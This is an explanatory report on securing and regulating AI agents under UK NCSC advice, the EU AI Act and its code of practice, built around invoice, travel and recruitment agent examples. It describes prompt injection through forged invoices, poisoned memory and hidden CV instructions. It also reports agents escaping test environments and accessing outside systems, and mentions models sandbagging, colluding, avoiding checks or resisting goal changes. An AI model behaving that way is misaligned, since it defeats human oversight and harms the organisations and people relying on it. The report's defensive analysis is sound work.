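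The NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for what agents do, and security staff to monitor agents much as they monitor users. That means keeping the agent's transcripts together with records of its network traffic, preferably in a form nobody can alter. Organisations might run early trials in office hours, when more people are available to watch.

Somebody must also be able to stop the agent immediately. Ending its program may not be enough, so the NCSC recommends being able to cut its network access and its connection to the model too. In the wholesaler's case, somebody would also have to cancel any payments the agent had scheduled with the bank, since the bank would still send them.

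Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that formal guidance would eventually replace this advice. The NCSC appears not to have published that guidance by early December 2026. Its post that month, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is about a different subject, so the August advice still applies.

### Is any of this binding?

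Neither document creates a legal duty, so an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring all the recommendations. According to RUSI, a defence and security think tank, the NCSC has a limited mandate, under which it can issue technical guidance but not enforce it. The joint guidance also carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Following every recommendation therefore gives an organisation no formal protection.

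For essential services, the advice can gain some force through the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which the NCSC introduced in 2018. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of services such as energy and transport to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. The CAF sets out the results that good security should achieve. *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* (Waller, 2025) explains that operators use it to demonstrate their resilience and regulators use it to evaluate them. Computer Weekly reports that nearly all UK bodies with cyber regulatory powers now use it.

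The current version, CAF 4.0, covers AI risk more fully than earlier ones. It was published in August 2025, before either document on agents, so it can't refer to them. But a regulator could use those documents to judge whether an operator has achieved one of the CAF's outcomes. Suppose an electricity company lets an agent share an administrator's account. The company would struggle to show that it controls access to its systems, and the NCSC's advice on separate identities would make the shared account harder to defend. The legal duty would still come from the NIS Regulations.

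The planned statutory code of practice could give the advice more weight. Hunt's *CAF v4.0 signals intent for future regulation* describes CAF 4.0 as deeply connected with the proposals behind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which makes the CAF a likely basis for the code. Breaching a statutory code is not usually an offence, but regulators and courts can normally take the breach into account. If ministers put separate identities or a shutdown procedure for agents into the code, an operator without them would need a good reason for not having them.

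The wholesaler doesn't run an essential service, so neither route is likely to apply to it directly. A large customer or an insurer may still require some of the measures in its contracts.

### Human approval at speed and volume

Of the safeguards in this advice, human approval depends most on whether people have time to review what an agent does. The NCSC acknowledged in its May post that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review. The DRCF makes a similar point about consumers, who may be unable to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously.

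Human review can also fail when an agent works slowly but handles too many tasks. Suppose the wholesaler grows until its agent handles 400 invoices a day, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours. The wholesaler might still nominally have a human in the loop, but a manager with two hours to spare would have 18 seconds for each invoice, enough to click "approve" but not to compare bank details with a supplier's file.

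The agencies recommend requiring approval only for actions where a mistake could do serious harm. Actions should be classified by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which ones need approval. If the wholesaler sets the threshold at £1,000 and only 40 of the 400 invoices exceed it, the manager can spend three minutes on each. The other 360 then depend on automatic controls. The threshold must also apply to the total the wholesaler pays a supplier, or the agent could avoid it by splitting a payment.

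Approvers also need information that the agent hasn't supplied. If a false note in the agent's memory has replaced a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, a manager who reads only the agent's summary will approve the payment to the fraudster. The agencies recommend independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs. For payments, the approval screen could show any difference between the agent's account number and the one in the supplier's file.

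A person on the loop has even less time. Many bank transfers in the UK arrive within seconds, so someone watching the payments can usually stop the next payment but not one already sent. In August 2026 the UK Defence Journal reported that the NCSC had called for continuous oversight of advanced models, but this helps only if the system leaves time to act. The agencies recommend pausing an agent automatically when it behaves unusually and limiting how fast it can work. The wholesaler could also hold each payment to a new account for a day.

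Human review does work in some settings. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) describes how agents in an AISI test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer caught the attempt. But the maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution, and so had more reason to be suspicious than a manager who approves hundreds of invoices a day from a familiar system.

The joint guidance doesn't say how many approvals one person can handle. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, argues that oversight rules written before launch may prove excessive or inadequate once an agent is working at scale, and that organisations should adjust them as they see how the agent behaves. Cunningham works for Darktrace, which sells that kind of monitoring, but the arithmetic supports the argument. An organisation could check by adding a few false invoices to the manager's queue each month and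 counting how many are approved.

### When a prompt injection succeeds

The NCSC doesn't expect developers to eliminate prompt injection. It advises them to assume that hostile prompts will reach a system and to limit what a successful one can do, according to IT Brief UK. In the joint guidance, the agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions but expect input controls to reduce the risk only partly.

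The agencies also suggest splitting the work among agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the wholesaler, the reader would open emails but have no access to the bank. It would give the actuator only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The actuator would never see the email and would take the bank details from a file the reader can't change. A planted instruction might still take over the reader, but it could not make the reader send money or supply a new account number.

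The model could still report a false amount. If the bank pays only known accounts, most fraudsters gain nothing from this, but a dishonest supplier could inflate its own invoices. A limit of £2,000 per payment would not stop the supplier from sending ten invoices. If the wholesaler also limits payments to £5,000 a day for each supplier and checks payments against orders every week, it could lose at most £25,000 to one supplier over the five working days before a check. The wholesaler can calculate that maximum without knowing how often injections succeed against the model, provided the limits are enforced outside the model.

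The agencies also suggest having a second agent check a task against policy before the first carries it out. They would accept the agreement of several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person when the stakes are high. But if the agents run on models with similar weaknesses, a message that deceives the first may deceive its checker too. A fixed rule at the bank avoids this problem because the bank's software doesn't interpret the text of the invoice.

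### Is a low-risk-only rule realistic?

Many organisations already use agents for more than the low-risk, non-sensitive tasks the agencies advise. According to the joint guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Cunningham wrote in August that organisations were putting agents into production before the standards for securing them were settled.

The NCSC also proposes using agents for national cyber defence, which is not a low-risk task. Its Cyber Shield would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses in British networks and "blue" agents to defend them, and Computer Weekly reports that these agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI among the NCSC's requirements for the system, along with control by the individual organisations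 taking part. Some risk may be justified, because attackers also use agents and a defence that waits for human approval may come too late.

The agencies advise caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also recommend approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if every organisation used agents only for low-risk tasks. The August advice is more flexible. In it, the NCSC accepts that some agents will work in production systems with little human intervention, and asks organisations to match their controls to the risk they are prepared to take. This advice is also easier to interpret loosely, because each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk.

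Read strictly, the May guidance means the wholesaler should not use an agent to pay invoices, because the work involves money and suppliers' bank details. A more workable reading is that the risk depends on both the subject of the agent's work and what the agent can do. An agent that prepares payments for a person to send is close to what the agencies had in mind, and one that can pay small sums to known accounts goes slightly further. An agent that can pay any sum to any account is well outside the advice, even if it performs well in tests.

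## What must developers of the most capable models show the EU?

The wholesaler can limit what its invoice agent may do, but it has no influence over the model behind the agent. The EU AI Act puts duties on the company that develops that model, with the strictest duties for the few companies that develop the most capable models. These companies have to test their models for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and document what they did. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

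### Models with systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties under the Act, such as giving technical documentation to vendors that build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. Systemic risk is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

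The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act contains a shortcut. If a developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) to train a model, the law presumes that the model passes the test. Engineers often estimate the number of operations as

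6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out just above the threshold. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Developers now seldom publish the figure, but the models behind most leading agents are newer and far more capable than that one, so they almost certainly exceed the threshold too.

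A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This power matters for agents because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

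The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A vendor that builds an invoice agent on an American model doesn't take over the American company's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the vendor would normally become the provider of a new model only if it retrained the existing one with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

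### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber attack.

Article 55 sets no pass marks and gives little detail. Independent experts supplied the detail in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), only the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models.

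Suppose a developer is training a model that will run agents. Under the Safety and Security chapter, it first writes a framework explaining how it will judge and manage risks. It adopts the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework must cover four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

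For each of these, the developer defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It might set one cyber tier at solving expert-level tasks and the next at taking over a small company's network unaided. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by April 2026. The framework links the tiers to safeguards. Since each company draws up its own tiers, two companies could put equally capable models in different ones.

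The developer then evaluates the model, both during development and before release, and leaves a safety margin for error. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

If the remaining risk is acceptable under the framework, the developer may go ahead. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or delay or restrict the model. The developer makes this decision itself and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

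By the time the model reaches the market, the AI Office should have a model report containing the test results, any outside evaluators' reports and the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Most of the report remains confidential, so the wholesaler can expect to see a summary at best.

The framework also has to name those responsible for managing risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the work into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance that the management works. So a manager who wants to release a model on time should not be the only person checking whether it is safe.

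### What the code requires for agents

The code lists many of the abilities that make a model useful in an agent as possible sources of risk, including acting autonomously, planning over long periods and operating a computer. Developers also have to consider whether a model tends to resist changes to its goals or collude with other models, what tools it can access and how closely people will supervise it. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

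Developers have to test the model under realistic conditions, which should include a scaffold and tools like those it will have in use, and enough effort to show what it can do. AISI found that the best models can complete much longer cyber tasks when they have more tokens, so a developer that tested only with a small token budget could put its model in too low a tier. The code also tells developers to guard against models that deliberately underperform, though nobody yet has a reliable way to rule that out.

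Some of the code's safeguards are specific to agents. For example, developers may provide ways to identify which model an agent runs on, or tools for monitoring incidents among many agents. They must also protect the model's parameters against theft by outsiders, employees or the model itself.

But the code is about systemic risk, and an agent that pays a forged invoice for £1,840 doesn't pose a systemic risk. A developer could follow the whole chapter and still sell a model that sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an email. However, a weakness that let an attacker hijack agents on a very large scale would count as a systemic risk.

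### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported at the time, and is still not on the list. The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (which makes Kimi), are not on it either.

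The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code. When it invited companies to sign, it promised them more predictability and less paperwork. It can also take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

A company that does not sign has the same legal duties as the signatories (Kroet, 2025), but it has to show in some other way that it meets them. Meta, for instance, could submit its own risk assessment, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its method is adequate.

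### The AI Office's powers

The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later for new models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Fines are possible for false or missing answers |
| Evaluate a model | The information received is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
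| Require measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| Order interim measures | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach |
| Fine the provider | The provider has had at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

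The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. A developer that could read those logs might train its next model to pass the same tests. As an interim measure, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings.

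Using these powers takes staff. In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU also plans to be able to evaluate models itself by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Until then, the Office can appoint independent experts. It can't require a developer to reduce a systemic risk without either its own evaluation or one from these experts.

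### What the AI Office has done since August

Before August, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it still prefers these discussions and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The Office took the first such step on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models about security. The security questions covered the theft of models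 by people or by AI, outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models in use. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

Two incidents in the summer made these questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control. The panel can trigger an evaluation by formally alerting the Office to a systemic risk.

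Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, the Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission appears not to have announced any evaluation, order or fine by early December 2026. It also has not published the companies' answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the requests have changed how either company tests its agents.

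### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

The Act may not cover such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and Constantin reports that lawyers think a research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority.

Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the model goes on the market. If an agent escapes while its developer is testing an unreleased model, the developer can argue that the Act does not yet apply. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt.

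The developer's argument is strongest for a model it never releases in the EU, because the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models on the EU market. It is weaker once the model, or a closely related one, is on sale there. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the Office can at least ask how they contain those models. The Office has taken a broad view so far. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described AI acting outside human control as one of the risks the rules address. The courts have not yet settled the point, which matters because developers often test an agent's most dangerous abilities before release.

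### The UK still relies on agreements

The UK has no equivalent of Article 55. Developers voluntarily let AISI test unreleased models, partly under legally non-binding memoranda of understanding that the government signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the UK's approach to AI regulation as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the US's.

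So far, the UK's voluntary approach has produced more public evidence about agents than the EU's compulsory one. But a developer can refuse AISI access, give it too little time for testing or withhold the version that matters most. The AI Office could fine a developer that refused it access.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In October 2026, the government moved some way towards them by tabling a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

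Smith opposes the clause and describes it in its broadest form. Even so, it would be a large change, since testing would no longer depend on a developer's consent. The clause has only been tabled, however, and until such a clause is in force, AISI still needs developers' consent.

### Does regulation delay access to models?

Smith objects that regulation already delays new models in Britain, and that a country without a leading developer of its own can't accept such delays. The evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US.

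That makes 68 cases across the two markets. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Most of the regulatory cases concern data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to tougher enforcement and slower clarification of the rules.

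The study therefore supports the claim that regulation has delayed some releases, but it is weaker evidence of how many. GovAI worked from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that also had commercial reasons. The rates also varied considerably among the four companies, with Meta the highest at about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until after the data ended. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. They did limit some models to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two.

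The percentages also give every release equal weight. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU had to wait once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived after 71 days. Developers in the EU could start building on that model on the same day as American developers, so a vendor of invoice agents would have lost no time.

Smith cites the 7% as a reason to worry about the new clause. But those delays happened without any such clause and were mostly over personal data, so they aren't evidence of what compulsory security testing would do. Such testing could still cause delays if the government insisted on finishing its tests before a release, or if the Commission used its power to keep a model off the market. Releases since August 2026 will give the first real evidence of whether delays like this happen in the EU.

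## When is an agent high-risk under the EU AI Act, and how is it assessed?

Most companies that sell agents build them on another company's model, so they have none of the model developer's duties. Their own duties under the AI Act depend mainly on the purpose they sell the agent for. If that purpose is on the Act's high-risk list, the agent will have to meet requirements on risk management, logs, human oversight and security, and undergo an assessment before it goes on sale. These requirements do not apply yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, the first high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027.

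The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model enough to cover them, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for companies. Some of the Act's rules therefore already apply to agents, such as the ban on harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

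### Classification by purpose

An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two systems with the same abilities can therefore fall into different classes if their intended purposes differ. According to the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, a tool that ranks job seekers for an employer is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker is not, even though both compare CVs with job descriptions.

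Article 6 classes AI systems as high-risk under two rules. The first covers products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI used as a safety component of such a product. It applies only if an outside body must assess the product or component. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

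A provider can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if the system only does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for an exemption from high-risk status. For other systems, the provider decides whether an exemption applies, but a market surveillance authority can overrule that decision. A provider that claims an exemption must still enter the system in an EU database, though Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the July amendment shortened the entry.

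The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. It appears not to have adopted one by early December.

The wholesaler's invoice agent would not be high-risk if a vendor sold it in the EU. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the laws they trigger, and classes an agent that processes and pays invoices as high-risk only if it also judges people's creditworthiness. The high-risk list covers uses that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that loses money to a forged invoice suffers none of these harms, so the Act's security requirements for high-risk systems don't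 protect it.

### An agent that books travel

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that books business trips. The agent is an AI system because it works with some autonomy and its decisions affect other computer systems. It isn't a safety component, so it isn't high-risk under Annex I.

The nearest entry in Annex III is point 4(b), on employment. It covers systems that make decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal, that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers. In one of the Commission's examples, an application suggests flights and hotels within a company's price limits and leaves employees free to choose others. This application falls outside point 4(b) because it helps with logistics and budgets and doesn't affect anyone's career.

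That application only makes suggestions, whereas the agent also buys the tickets. Buying them makes a mistake more expensive but does not change the purpose, so the agent should also be outside Annex III. The result would change if the vendor added a score for how cheaply each employee travels and advertised it for annual appraisals, because the agent would then be evaluating workers.

### An agent that ranks job applicants

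A second vendor sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and books interviews with the best ones. Annex III lists this use in point 4(a), on recruitment.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that ranks job candidates. The European Commission's draft guidelines explain that scoring or ranking people is more than a narrow procedural task, and that evaluating a particular case is more than preparing for a decision. Ranking candidates by their likely suitability will usually also be profiling, which rules out an exemption. The vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by requiring a recruiter to approve each shortlist, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

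The vendor might instead split the work among separate agents for extracting facts from CVs, scoring candidates and booking interviews. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt when sold alone, but the Commission would assess the agents together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a candidate. It names agentic systems as an example of where this combined assessment applies.

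The Commission's draft is inconsistent about when linked agents are high-risk. One paragraph covers them only if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Another can be read as denying the exemption to any part of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems". On that reading, an interview scheduler could become high-risk merely because a company connected it to its other agents. The narrower reading fits the rest of the draft better, since the Commission also accepts exemptions for functions that are genuinely separable.

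### An office agent that a customer uses for recruitment

The third agent is a general office assistant that reads files, writes emails and manages calendars. A French retailer buys it, and a year later its HR department sets it up to rank job applicants.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because a customer could use them for high-risk purposes. Under the draft guidelines, the answer depends on how the vendor presents the tool. If the vendor markets it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a recruiter using the agent to compare candidates. The vendor would then have been the provider of a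 high-risk system since the first sale, and a retailer using the agent to compare candidates would only be a deployer.

If the vendor clearly excluded recruitment everywhere, the agent was not high-risk when the retailer bought it. The retailer then changed the agent's purpose, which under Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. It must now meet the same requirements as the vendor of a purpose-built recruitment agent. A customer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

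The retailer will need information that only the vendor has. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must normally supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps the vendor's agent out of the high-risk class therefore also frees the vendor from helping the retailer. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but doesn't make clear whether a vendor that has ruled out high-risk use must sign one. A retailer in this position would do better to buy an agent made for recruitment.

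Many cases will be less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company whose recruiters rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills. It is uncertain whether this use changes the assistant's purpose. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary customers into providers. Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, was among those that gave support or input to the series by the think tank CERRE in which the paper appears, but the uncertainty the paper describes is real.

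An agent can also start ranking people even if nobody set it up to. Suppose a manager at the retailer tells the office agent to keep the Lille store fully staffed. The agent finds a folder of applications, draws up a shortlist and invites three people to interviews. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it presupposes that somebody chose the new purpose. The retailer can avoid the problem by denying the office agent access to the applications folder, as least privilege would also require.

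### What the provider must build

Four of the Act's requirements matter most for the security of the recruitment agent.

**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and test the system against metrics it has set in advance. For the recruitment agent, the risks include ranking women lower than equally qualified men and sending rejections to candidates nobody has considered. The second risk arises only because the agent can send emails, so the provider must examine the agent's tools as well as its rankings.

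**Logs (Article 12).** The system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. A conventional ranking program might need to record only its inputs and scores. For an agent, the law firm Bristows recommends a detailed record of why the agent chose each tool and which earlier decisions led to each action. The model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted, because it may not reflect the real cause.

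**Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. These measures must be stronger for more autonomous systems. Bristows sees a tension here, because companies buy agents to reduce human involvement. An agent rewarded in training for reaching a goal may also have learned to avoid checks to reach it faster. The provider could let the recruitment agent book interviews freely but have the email system hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it, rather than rely on an instruction to the agent.

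Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an appropriate level of **accuracy, robustness and cyber security**, and to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must also withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit its weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model err. A CV with hidden instructions to rank its author first is one such input, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

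Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It can hardly require that every attack fail, since developers can't yet rule out prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's privileges have to be enforced outside the model. In the recruitment agent, developers could block the program that scores one CV from accessing the other candidates' scores or email. An instruction hidden in a CV might then raise that candidate's score, but it couldn't lower anyone else's or send a job offer.

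### What the deployer must do

The retailer has its own duties under Article 26 when it uses the recruitment agent. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the agent's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the agent, suspend its use if a risk appears, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

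Article 26 has no separate rule about the permissions a deployer gives an agent, so the provider's instructions are important. If they limit the agent to the applications folder and the retailer connects it to every personnel file, the retailer is in breach. If the instructions don't limit access, a breach is harder to prove. Providers also have difficulty writing good instructions for systems they can't see, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen these information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers.

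### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on the market. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment alone.

| Type of agent | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants, or has another Annex III purpose outside biometrics | The provider |
| Has a biometric purpose in Annex III, and the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
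| Has a biometric purpose, and the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, or a market surveillance authority if the customer is a police, migration or asylum authority |
| Is a medical device or another Annex I product that needs outside assessment | A notified body, under the law for that product |

The vendor of the recruitment agent first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the agent's technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, including the four above, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. If all these checks pass, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the agent in the EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years.

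This procedure does not require an outsider to test the agent by attacking it. The vendor chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and what result is acceptable, and an authority may look at these choices only after something has gone wrong. The CE mark shows only that the vendor has declared the agent compliant, so a customer should ask for the test results.

### When a change requires a new assessment

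A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Under the Act, a change made after the system goes on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. A change that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment does not count. According to Schnurr, the Commission's general guide to product rules allows a provider to reuse old tests for anything the modification hasn't affected.

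Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that bought a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system to decide promotions, adds staff records and has it analyse candidates' videos | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear, because the purpose is similar but more people are affected |
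| The retailer retrains it on the latest year's applications | Unclear if its accuracy shifts between groups of people |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code does not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model, with a large effect on accuracy | Depends on whether the first assessment covered such updates |

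If the retailer makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment.

Agents undergo such changes more often than conventional software, and some happen without anyone deciding to make them. According to Bristows's summary, Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which can look identical from outside. An agent may choose among tools that its provider has documented and tested, which is unlikely to be a substantial modification. It may keep learning from its users, which can be a substantial modification, though the provider usually controls how it learns. Or its behaviour may drift in ways nobody designed, for example because it finds a new way to combine two tools.

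This could happen to the recruitment agent through its memory. Suppose the agent notes each time a recruiter rejects one of its suggestions. After six months, it may have learned from these notes to avoid candidates with career breaks, many of them mothers. It would then be discriminating, even though its code, model and tools are the same as on the day of the assessment. To detect this, the provider would need a copy of the memory from that day and a fixed set of test applications to run again. Bristows similarly recommends regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and controls, and automatic alerts when its behaviour moves too far from the assessed version.

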